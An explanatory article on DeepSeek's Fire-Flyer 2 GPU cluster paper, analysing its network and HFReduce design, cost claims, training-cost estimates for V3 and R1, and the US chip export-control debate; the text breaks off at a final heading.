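# DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer AI-HPC paper and the debate over Chinese AI computing power

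## The Fire-Flyer 2 cluster: how it was built and what the paper measured

Fire-Flyer 2 is a computing cluster that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer built in 2021 to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. It has about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model of graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used to train and run such models. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also heads DeepSeek, an AI company that the fund set up in 2023 and owns. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), whose title uses the abbreviation for high-performance computing, described the cluster in August 2024 and reported about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's standard system at half the cost. The paper appeared that November in the proceedings of a supercomputing conference in Atlanta, *SC24* (IEEE, 2024), which lists Liang as an author. DeepSeek's models became famous two months later, and commentators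 have cited the cluster on several sides of a dispute over what those models cost and whether US limits on chip sales to China work.

### Two clusters and two export rules

High-Flyer built a smaller cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, before Fire-Flyer 2. *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu's (于丽丽, 2023) interview with Liang for the Chinese outlet Waves, reports that the first had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan, while the second had about 10,000 A100s and cost about 1 billion yuan. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters found the same figures on the company's website and in its WeChat posts, and reported that the first cluster was running in 2020 and the second was complete a year later. The Washington think tank CSIS converts the spending on both to roughly $180 million at the time. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* adds that only four other companies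 in China, all large technology firms, then held that many chips.

The accounts differ slightly on the chips and dates. Baptista says the first cluster also used A100s, which is hard to reconcile with Yu's remark that High-Flyer was among the first companies in the Asia-Pacific region to get an A100, in 2021. The University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI, 2025) dates the purchase of the 10,000 chips to 2020 and says they were the version with 40 gigabytes of memory.

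Liang told Yu that the hedge fund would have needed only a few cards for purely quantitative investing. He said it bought more out of curiosity about the limits of AI. OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing power.

Whichever of these dates is right, the chips arrived before the US restrictions. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the A100 and its successor, the H100 (Baptista puts the A100 ban a month earlier). Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, until a second rule barred that too in October 2023. The cluster's design was therefore frugal because money was limited, not because of export controls. In *开始使用 hfai* (2022), posted in April of that year, High-Flyer was already inviting outside users to apply for time on Fire-Flyer 2 and described the communication software at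 the centre of the later paper.

### What a training cluster does

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in many small steps. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data to produce a list of proposed corrections, called gradients. Before the next step, an operation called all-reduce adds up the lists and gives every GPU the sum. The GPUs may have to wait while it runs, so a cluster's useful speed depends on the connections between its chips as well as on the chips themselves.

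Large models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers split them across several. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different GPUs, while tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic within a layer. A mixture-of-experts model has parts called experts and uses only some of them for each piece of text. This saves computation, but when the experts are on different GPUs, the GPUs have to send each piece of text to its experts and back.

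### Cheaper servers, a much smaller network

Nvidia sells the A100 in two forms. The SXM version is a module that connects to neighbouring modules through fast direct wiring called NVLink, and Nvidia's own server, the DGX-A100, uses eight of them. The PCIe version is a card that fits a standard slot. High-Flyer put eight PCIe cards in each of its servers, which were ordinary machines with AMD processors, and at first did not use NVLink.

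The larger departure was in the network, because each Fire-Flyer 2 server has one network card instead of the DGX-A100's nine. At eight GPUs per server, 10,000 GPUs require 1,250 servers, so High-Flyer's network had to connect about 1,250 cards, while a DGX network of that size would have to connect more than 11,000. An and colleagues count 122 switches in their design, compared with 1,320 in the DGX equivalent.

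DeepSeek also economised on the network layout. The network is a fat tree, in which switches near the servers connect to higher layers of switches, with enough links to prevent congestion in the middle. A single tree with 1,600 ports would have needed three layers and 200 switches. DeepSeek instead joined two trees of 800 ports each, which need only two layers, and put the saving on networking at 40%. By default, the scheduling software keeps jobs of fewer than 128 GPUs inside one of the two zones.

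Storage and computation share this network, so incoming training data can block the gradients. The engineers gave each type of traffic its own virtual lane with a fixed share of capacity and spread the storage servers evenly across the switches. They fixed the routes in advance because adaptive routing had spread congestion further. They also turned off the network cards' standard congestion control, having found no settings that suited both gradients and storage.

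### Where "half the cost" comes from

The paper reports that the cluster delivers 80% of DGX performance, but it puts the cost at 60% of DGX's in one place and at half in another. Its tables support both figures because they compare different things.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 design |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per GPU, matrix multiplication | 83% | 100% |
| Price per server | 60% | 100% |
| Power per server | about 60% | 100% |
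| Network cards per server | 1 | 9 |
| Switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative price, servers and network | 11,600 | 23,000 |

A Fire-Flyer 2 server costs 60% as much as a DGX server. With the network included, the cluster costs about half as much as its DGX equivalent (11,600 against 23,000, or 50.4%). The servers account for about two thirds of the saving and the network for one third. For the same money, the servers alone give 1.38 times the DGX's speed, and the whole cluster gives about 1.65 times.

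That second ratio makes the design look better than it is. Matrix multiplication is the basic arithmetic of training, and a GPU does it without using the network. The 83% therefore reflects the slower chip but not the reduced network, while the price includes the savings from buying less network equipment. A fair test would have timed the same model on both systems, but An and colleagues report no such test. They also don't state the unit of their relative prices, so nobody can check them against invoices. Their comparison leaves out the wages of the several dozen developers who wrote the software, which they describe as a fraction of the hardware bill.

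Energy needs a similar correction. A server that draws 40% less power but works at 83% of the speed uses 0.60 ÷ 0.83, or 72%, of the energy for the same work, a saving of about 28%. This is approximate, because the paper measured power while training an image-recognition model and speed on matrix multiplication. It puts the whole cluster's draw at just over 3 megawatts. Liang told Yu that electricity and maintenance cost about 1% of the hardware price per year. That looks low, because 1% of a billion-yuan cluster is 10 million yuan, which would cover a year at 3 megawatts only if power cost less than 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour and maintenance were free.

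### HFReduce: adding on the ordinary processors

With no NVLink and one network card per server, Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, ran slowly. High-Flyer wrote a replacement for the all-reduce, HFReduce, which moves the adding from the GPUs to the server's ordinary processors (CPUs). It works in four steps:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients, chunk by chunk, into the server's main memory.
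2. When all eight copies of a chunk have arrived, the CPU adds them, so eight lists become one.
3. The servers combine their sums over the network along a double binary tree. In a binary tree each server adds what it receives from the servers below it to its own sum and passes the result up; the total then travels back down. Servers at the bottom have little to do, so the method runs two trees at once, each with half the data, and a server at the bottom of one sits higher up in the other.
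4. The CPU writes the finished total back to the eight GPUs.

The chunks are pipelined, so different chunks go through different steps at the same time. A dedicated copying unit on each GPU handles the transfers, so the arithmetic units can keep training, whereas NCCL's all-reduce occupies some of those arithmetic units.

In a test with 186 mebibytes of data on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, An and colleagues measured 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers with HFReduce and 1.6 to 4.8 with NCCL. They attribute part of the gap to the data's route. NCCL passes data around a ring of GPUs. With *n* GPUs, each unit of data makes 2*n* − 1 hops, which creates (2*n* − 1)/*n*, or nearly two, units of PCIe traffic per GPU. HFReduce sends each unit to main memory once and back once, which uses one unit of two-way capacity. They attribute the rest of the gap to a flaw in the servers. Engineers at AMD and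 Nvidia helped establish that this generation of AMD processors lacks a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, which limited those transfers to about 9 gibibytes per second. HFReduce avoids the problem by going through main memory. It is therefore a good workaround for these particular machines, but An and colleagues do not claim that it would beat NCCL on a DGX.

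Main memory then becomes the bottleneck, and the ceiling is easy to derive. For each unit of gradient data:

- the copies from eight GPUs take 8 writes;
- adding them takes 8 reads and 1 write;
- the exchange with other servers takes 3 reads and 2 writes;
- the copy back takes 2 reads.

That makes 24 memory operations. The server's memory can move about 320 gigabytes per second in practice, so the ceiling is 320 ÷ 24, or about 13.3 gigabytes per second. The last item is only 2 because the software reads the result once for every four GPUs and serves all four from the processor's cache. Plain copying would take 8 reads and lower the ceiling to 10.7.

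The Fire-Flyer AI-HPC paper predicted about 12 gigabytes per second after allowing for the network, but reports a measured rate of slightly over 8. It attributes the shortfall to another trait of the AMD processors. Two of the eight GPUs share one port into the CPU, which carries about 37 gigabytes per second, although the pair could deliver 54.

As language models grew, High-Flyer bought NVLink bridges to connect the PCIe cards in pairs. Each pair now adds its gradients together before sending them to the CPU, and HFReduce exceeds 10 gigabytes per second. The bridges also made tensor parallelism practical, but they reduced reliability. Of 12,970 GPU errors logged over a year, 5,521 (43%) were NVLink faults. Most of the others were of types usually caused by users' software, and excluding those raises the NVLink share to 94%.

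### Storage, scheduling and recovery

The file system, 3FS, spreads data over 180 storage servers with 16 solid-state drives each. The storage specialist Lockwood calculates a raw capacity of 44 petabytes, about half of it usable because 3FS keeps two copies of everything. The drives can supply the cluster with 8 terabytes per second. A scheduler, HAI Platform, assigns whole servers to users and can interrupt any job, so each job's code must be able to save its state and resume later. According to the paper, the scheduler achieves 99% utilisation. Long training runs save their state every five minutes, which takes seconds, so a hardware failure loses at most the last five minutes of work. A weekly test program takes faulty servers out of service.

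### How far the tests go

An and colleagues measured how much training speeds up as a job spreads over more GPUs. At 100% efficiency, doubling the number of GPUs would halve the time each training step takes.

DeepSeekMoE-16B, a small mixture-of-experts model, took 79.615 seconds per step on 40 GPUs and 6.535 seconds on 640. It ran 12.2 times faster on 16 times as many GPUs, an efficiency of 76%. Efficiency was still 93% at 320 GPUs, so most of the loss came from the final doubling, which made the job only 1.64 times faster.

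The Fire-Flyer AI-HPC paper reports 91% efficiency for LLaMA-13B, a Meta model without experts, when scaling from 64 to 512 GPUs, but its published times give about 82%. The step time falls from 64.118 to 9.717 seconds, a 6.6-fold gain on eight times the GPUs. The same calculation reproduces the paper's DeepSeekMoE figures to the second decimal, so the 91% looks like a slip, either in the percentage or in one of the times (a step time of 8.8 seconds on 512 GPUs would have given 91%). The lower figure is safer to use.

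Two further tests, both on models that were already old, compare the in-house software with the widely used PyTorch library on the same cluster. With the in-house software, training the image model VGG16 took half as long, and training GPT2-medium, a small language model from 2019, took nearly half as long.

None of the tests came close to using all 10,000 GPUs. The largest training job used 640, about 6% of the cluster, and the all-reduce test went up to 1,440. The paper documents a machine that many users shared and that performed well on jobs of up to several hundred GPUs. How a single job would have run on the whole cluster is unknown.

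### From one network card to eight

One network card per server was a reasonable choice for the models of 2021, because in an all-reduce the gradients of eight GPUs can be added inside the server and only the sum has to go out. In a mixture-of-experts model, the GPUs exchange pieces of text in an all-to-all pattern, with each GPU sending different data to many others. This data can't be added up first, so the traffic of all eight GPUs queues for the one card. Even pipeline parallelism caused queues, and the engineers had to stagger the eight GPUs' transfers. A 16-billion-parameter model was small enough that the delays were tolerable, but DeepSeek-V3, which followed in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters.

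The 2024 paper ends with a plan for servers that would still use PCIe chips but have one network card per GPU, on a network divided into several separate planes. The engineers were also considering replacing InfiniBand, the specialised network technology of Fire-Flyer 2, with cheaper Ethernet-based switches.

DeepSeek built part of that plan. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the cluster of H800s on which the company trained V3. Each server has eight GPUs, each paired with its own InfiniBand card. Each pair in a server connects to a different plane, so the cluster in effect has eight parallel networks. This design keeps the tree at two layers, as in Fire-Flyer 2, and the paper estimates that the network costs $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer tree. In the paper's tests, V3 trained at the same speed on this network as on a conventional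 single-plane one.

DeepSeek dropped other cost-saving choices from 2021. The H800s are SXM modules, and storage has its own network, reached through a ninth network card. The GPUs also no longer avoid all communication work. During V3's training, up to 20 of each H800's processing blocks handled traffic. But DeepSeek still kept as much communication as possible inside the server. Export rules had cut the H800's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, yet it was still about four times as fast as a network card. Zhao and colleagues therefore restricted each piece of text to experts on at most four servers. Each piece crosses the network once per server, and NVLink then distributes it within the server.

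DeepSeek also kept using 3FS and released it as open source in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that in the company's benchmark, the 180 storage servers reached 6.6 terabytes per second while training jobs read another 1.4, which together match the 8 terabytes per second in the 2024 paper. The old A100s also stayed in use. Baptista reports in *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* that DeepSeek later acknowledged preparing experiments for its reasoning model R1 on A100s, with a smaller model.

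The new network could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs. DeepSeek installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

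## What different sides concluded from the cluster

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in the US App Store, and Nvidia had lost about 17% of its market value, more than $600 billion, in a single day. CSIS notes that much of the early commentary suggested demand for AI chips might collapse. DeepSeek had built R1 on its V3 model. A month before R1's release, it had put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million.

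Policymakers in Washington wanted to know how DeepSeek had built its models under export controls. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s became part of the answer, and DeepSeek's August 2024 engineering paper on Fire-Flyer became political evidence. But most people in the debate cited only the number of chips or V3's technical report, not the paper itself.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek inventive

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a think-tank commentary published two days after Nvidia's fall, argues that American laboratories have so much computing power that they feel little pressure to economise. Chinese engineers, it says, know they can't win by amassing the best chips, so the controls push them to develop training methods that need fewer chips and that American laboratories neglect. Brookings considers it inevitable that China will make its own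 advanced chips, and argues that it will then have both the chips and the methods. Brookings said its argument depended on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, was less cautious and called China's efficiency gains "a direct response" to the restrictions.

Brookings cites V3 as its evidence and mentions neither Fire-Flyer 2 nor the A100s. The cluster's dates complicate its argument, because High-Flyer chose the cheaper design before there were any export controls. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, An and colleagues explain that PCIe cards were good enough because many popular models of the time had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory. They left out NVLink to save money and keep the machines stable. They say ByteDance, TikTok's owner, also started with PCIe cards and moved to a DGX-like design when language models arrived.

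Fire-Flyer 2's design was also a poor fit for a company short of chips, because it saved money but required more GPUs. Each GPU delivered 80% of the performance of one in a DGX cluster, so a buyer would need 1.25 times as many A100s to match that cluster. Liang said in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

The scarcity argument fits V3 better. The industry analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, pointed out that many of DeepSeek's methods suit chips with slow links, such as the H800. But some of V3's best-known engineering dealt with the network between servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that traffic between experts on different servers would have taken about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that runs the two at the same time. The export rule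 had slowed the links inside a server, not this network, so a laboratory with H100s would have faced much the same problem.

DeepSeek's engineers also had practice with slow networks. Fire-Flyer 2's single network card gave each GPU about 3 gigabytes per second, while the H800 cluster gave each GPU 50.

None of this refutes Brookings' conclusion, because chip limits matter less against a team that gets more out of each chip, wherever it learned to do so. NSDPI's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) similarly argues that engineering methods spread easily and can make up for restricted hardware. The usual reply is that American companies can apply the same methods, which DeepSeek published, to far more chips. In *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) compares these efficiency gains to Henry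 Ford finding a way to drive ten times as far on the same fuel, which would have made oil reserves more valuable.

Ford's oil is a good analogy if the controls are meant to preserve a lead, but a weaker one if they are meant to keep a particular capability out of China, because each gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips that capability requires. FAI accepts this, and expected models at the 2024 level to spread regardless of what governments did.

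### A head start and a late rule

Defenders of the export controls pointed out that the cluster predated them. In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND suggest that DeepSeek's efficiency "may stem from its extensive pre-export-control compute access". They mention the cluster of 10,000 A100s, which they call the first of its kind in Asia, but not the Fire-Flyer paper. They reason that AI research consists largely of experiments, many of which fail, so a company with more chips can try more ideas.

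The paper strengthens their case more than they seem to have realised. An and colleagues state that Fire-Flyer 2 supports the training of DeepSeek's language models, so the A100s did contribute to the research that led to V3, though it is harder to say how much.

Lin and Heim also answer the claim that controls backfire. They argue that efficiency improves everywhere, since the computing power needed for a given result has halved about every eight months for twelve years, a 262,000-fold reduction. They add that scarcity may encourage economy but also limits experiments, and that startups with few chips would lead the field if scarcity helped more than it hurt. Finally, they argue that controls take time to work, and that DeepSeek bought its A100s before the rules and trained V3 on H800s, which the first rule had failed to stop. The startup argument is the weakest of these because large companies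 also have more money and staff, so their lead is little evidence of how moderate scarcity affects a well-funded laboratory like DeepSeek.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, takes the A100 figure from the Financial Times. He adds that High-Flyer was already obsessed with efficient computing before the controls, as trading firms usually are, and that judging the controls requires asking how far China would have got without them. Allen also made his case to a House of Representatives committee. His explanation of how the first rule went wrong is his most useful contribution.

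The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded both a threshold for processing power and a threshold for the speed of connections to other chips. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the thresholds, and did not realise the company could alter chips it had already made. Chip designers include spare circuits and electrical fuses so a manufacturer can switch off a defective part and still sell the chip. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their connections, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 took some minor re-engineering but kept the H100's processing power.

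Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. Lin and Heim say it did by November. The government didn't correct the problem until October 2023, and over those twelve months Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China, including some chips with little use in AI. RAND and FAI describe the responsible agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, as short of staff and resources. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that draws on Allen and on V3's technical report, wanted the government to set up a technical team to spot such loopholes early.

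Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s to China at the time, but a separate rule forbids supplying chips for a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as at least 200 petaflops of single-precision computing power within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP also thinks the cluster that trained V3 probably broke this rule. If so, stricter enforcement might have prevented the cluster even though the export thresholds still allowed H800 sales.

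Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, reaches a similar conclusion in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, without mentioning the A100s or the paper. He argues that the controls were meant to stop China from getting the millions of chips he expected the most powerful models to require in 2026 or 2027, not a few tens of thousands. In his view, DeepSeek's success with a smaller number was therefore no sign that the controls had failed. In a related prediction, FAI said the rules had taken full effect only in October 2023 and would hurt more as Chinese companies' stockpiled chips aged.

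A purchase made in 2021 can't show whether a 2022 rule worked. The H800s do show that the first version of the rule failed to do what its designers intended, a conclusion both Brookings and RAND could accept. In early 2025, the claim that the corrected rules would work was still a forecast.

### A lost market and a stronger rival

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected to the controls for a different reason. Fortune (2025) reported that at a trade show in Taipei in May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said they had given Chinese chip companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. Huang also said that Nvidia's share of China's AI-chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration, according to Ma (2025) in the state newspaper China Daily. The administration began in January 2021, almost two years before the first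 controls, so the controls may not account for the whole fall. In June, according to Fortune (2025), Nvidia left China out of its financial forecasts.

Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave a similar account from the Chinese side. CSIS reports that Ren told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

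Allen disputes the commercial half of the argument. Nvidia could sell every chip its manufacturer could make, so chips that did not go to China went to other customers, most of them American. While the shortage lasted, Nvidia could lose market share in China without losing sales overall. This does not address the longer-term worry that a protected Chinese industry will catch up.

By late 2026 both camps had become more guarded. In the state-run Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a long halt in Nvidia shipments could speed up the shift to domestic chips. But another analyst, Xiang Ligang, expected the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for "quite some time". China's Commerce Ministry has protested against a new US rule on remote access to chips. The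 protest is some evidence against the claim that controls help China, though a policy can hurt chip buyers now and help Chinese chipmakers later.

Nvidia changed its tone as well. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, given to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) still held that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. But he also called export compliance essential to national security, and he did not repeat the claim that the controls had failed. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* reports that during nearly twelve hours of questioning two days earlier, he did not repeat his past assurances that nobody was diverting Nvidia chips to China.

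Fire-Flyer 2 provides little evidence about Chinese-made chips, since High-Flyer built it from American GPUs and processors. An and colleagues called Huawei's Ascend chips competitive with Nvidia's, citing Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, but judged the software for such alternatives less mature.

### What happened when a policy paper cited the engineering

In a note of 21 February 2025, NSDPI, the University of Virginia institute, drew directly on the Fire-Flyer paper and correctly repeated that the cluster delivered nearly 80% of DGX performance for 60% of the cost. It added that "the same efficiencies were likely applied" to the later H800 clusters.

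Most of the savings in the Fire-Flyer paper did not carry over to DeepSeek's V3 cluster. The savings came mainly from using PCIe cards and one network card per server, and DeepSeek had given up both by the time it built that cluster. It kept the two-layer network, but this accounts for only a small part of the original saving. The 60% figure therefore can't be used to estimate what DeepSeek paid for its H800 servers.

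NSDPI makes a plainer mistake about V3, which it describes as "running primarily on A100 hardware". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published two months earlier, states that DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s and counts the whole effort in H800 GPU-hours. NSDPI itself explains that FP8, a compact 8-bit number format, needs a newer chip than the A100, but it associates the format with R1. DeepSeek had already used FP8 for most of the heavy arithmetic in training V3, so the run as described could not have taken place on A100s. NSDPI also found no confirmation of a separate H800 cluster, although the technical report describes one.

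The error matters for policy. V3 ran on H800s, so the gap in the 2022 rule made a difference. If it had run on A100s, DeepSeek would have caught up using only chips it owned before the controls, and no later rule on chip sales could have prevented that. The correct account therefore supports NSDPI's main recommendation, that the government should update its controls faster, better than NSDPI's own account does.

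The Fire-Flyer paper is good evidence that High-Flyer owned a large cluster before the US export rules and had engineers who could run it cheaply. It has no information on what the company bought afterwards.

### Where the sides part

Brookings' case depends on V3 having been cheap and DeepSeek having been short of chips. The $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and experiments. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that its total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion. If so, the company was not very short of chips by the standards of early 2025.

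Even defenders of the export controls disagree about whether a chip shortage slowed DeepSeek. Amodei wrote that the company was not substantially more constrained than its American rivals. RAND, FAI and IFP all quote Liang's complaint about the chip ban as proof that the controls were hurting DeepSeek. Both views could be right if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but too few for what it wanted to do next.

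## What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek got its $5.6 million figure for V3 by multiplying the GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) in the final training run by an assumed rental price. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* counts 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s at $2 per hour, or $5.576 million. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), took 2.664 million of those GPU-hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, the whole run would take 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

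DeepSeek counted the hours, but because it used its own cluster, it assumed the $2 price as an estimate of what a customer might have paid to rent one. The total also leaves out wages and "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers retrain a model with one component removed or changed to see what that component contributes.

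### Whether the hours are believable

Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had understated the GPU-hours used to train V3. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by the AI research group Epoch AI, tested this with the standard rule that training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens requires about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is only 23% of what the chips could do at peak speed in the reported GPU-hours. If DeepSeek had hidden most of its GPU-hours, the percentage would look too high. Instead, it was low enough that Epoch AI wondered why the run had needed so many GPU-hours, which it attributed to heavy data traffic between the model's experts. Epoch AI also assumed that DeepSeek used the slower PCIe version of the H800, but DeepSeek used the faster SXM version,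 so the true percentage is even lower.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's count. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, which implies a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. The number of GPU-hours is therefore much more certain than the dollar cost.

### Three ways of counting

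The rental value of a final training run is useful for comparing how efficiently two laboratories train. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CSIS quotes, agrees but calls it "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost". Alternatives are to count the purchase price of the machines or the cost of the whole research programme, including staff and failed experiments.

| What is counted | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
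|---|---|---|
| V3's final run, at rental prices | $5.576 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at an assumed $2 |
| Building Fire-Flyer 2 | about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) | High-Flyer's own statements |
| Building two data centres | over 1.2 billion yuan ($180 million) | Financial Times, via CSIS |
| Hardware over the company's history | over $500 million | SemiAnalysis, as a minimum |
| Servers | about $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis, from its estimate of the chips |
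| The whole programme behind V3 | no reliable total | |

High-Flyer's construction costs are the most reliable figures for what the machines cost, although they come from the company itself. The Financial Times figure adds little independent support because it matches the sum of the costs High-Flyer reported for its two clusters, so it probably comes from the same source.

SemiAnalysis published both of its estimates on 31 January 2025. It was confident of the $500 million minimum, but the $1.6 billion depends on its count of DeepSeek's chips, for which CSIS says it cited anonymous industry sources. Even if the count is right, the $1.6 billion is not what V3 cost, because, according to SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research.

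SemiAnalysis adds $944 million for operating the servers, presumably over several years. Liang put electricity and maintenance at 1% of the servers' cost per year. That would be $16 million a year for $1.6 billion of servers, so the two figures almost certainly cover different expenses.

The cost of the whole programme is the hardest to estimate. In his 2023 interview with Yu, Liang said replicating an existing model was cheap because a company could follow published papers and succeed in a few tries. He said research cost more because it required more people and many experiments and comparisons. According to SemiAnalysis, for example, a team took several months to develop multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek method that reduces the memory a model needs while answering.

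Cunningham (2026) suggests in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that a final training run may account for one fifth or less of a programme's total computation. If that held for V3, the programme would have used at least 14 million GPU-hours, which would cost at least $28 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This would have taken the 2,048 H800s more than nine months. The estimate is rough because Cunningham was discussing a much larger model from 2026.

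Wages would add to this cost. SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and reported an allegation that the company offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Paying everyone that much would cost $195 million a year. That figure is surely far too high, but it shows that wages could easily exceed the $5.6 million. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not very different from that of American laboratories.

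### V3 on the old cluster

A cheap training run can depend on an expensive cluster, as a calculation with Fire-Flyer 2 shows. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and the H800 at roughly three times that. At that ratio, V3's 2.788 million H800-hours equal about 8.4 million A100-hours, which would occupy the whole cluster of 10,000 A100s for about 836 hours, or five weeks.

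Yu suggested to Liang that GPUs lose about 20% of their value each year, though Liang thought the loss was smaller. At 20%, a billion-yuan cluster loses 200 million yuan a year, or about 19 million yuan in five weeks. Counting only the depreciation over those five weeks would put V3's cost at less than $3 million, but High-Flyer would first have had to spend about $150 million on the cluster.

The five-week estimate depends on two generous assumptions. One is that peak BF16 speed is a fair basis for comparison. V3 mostly used FP8, which the A100 does not support and the H800 can process up to twice as fast as BF16. If V3 got the full benefit of FP8, the A100s would need up to ten weeks. Five weeks could still be enough for the arithmetic alone. Each A100 would have to sustain about 110 trillion operations per second, half of the 220 trillion that *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* reports for matrix multiplication.

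The other assumption is that the network could move data fast enough, and it probably could not. Epoch AI estimated that sending every token to its experts once would move about 10²⁰ bytes. If all of that crossed the network between servers, V3's H800 cluster, with 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, would need about 11 days. Fire-Flyer 2 has about 3 gigabytes per second per GPU, so even with all 10,000 GPUs it would need about 37 days. The experts' results also have to be sent back, and both transfers happen again when the training software calculates corrections to the model, which makes roughly four transfers, or five months. DeepSeek's later rule of sending each token to at most four servers might halve this, but the transfers would still take longer than the arithmetic.

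### What R1 added

SemiAnalysis noticed that the first R1 paper did not mention how much computing the model had required. It suspected that DeepSeek had kept quiet because the answer would reveal more GPUs than its public story suggested. DeepSeek gave an answer in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) puts the cost at $294,000, again at $2 per H800-hour:

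| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Those twelve days of training would not have required a large undisclosed stock of GPUs, so the disclosure weakens SemiAnalysis's suspicion about this training, though not its estimate of the company's total hardware. Epoch AI had guessed that the training cost about $1 million, and warned that it did not know how many answers the model produced at each training step.

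heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported the figure under a headline that put "AI training costs" at less than $300,000. That is misleading, because DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3 and the $294,000 covers only the added training. The final runs for both models come to about $5.9 million. The R1 figure also appears to leave out the preparatory experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, since the supplement's cost table has no entry for them.

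DeepSeek had already disclosed that it owned A100s thirteen months before this mention of them, when An and colleagues published their paper under the company's name. The paper's abstract gives the number as 10,000. Some press reports wrongly described the later mention as DeepSeek's first admission to owning such chips.

DeepSeek may also have benefited from work that other companies paid for. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) cites media reports that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which could have saved computing. DeepSeek says in its supplement that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says it did not add such material intentionally. No one has reliably estimated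 the value of any such benefit.

### An expected price or a real advance

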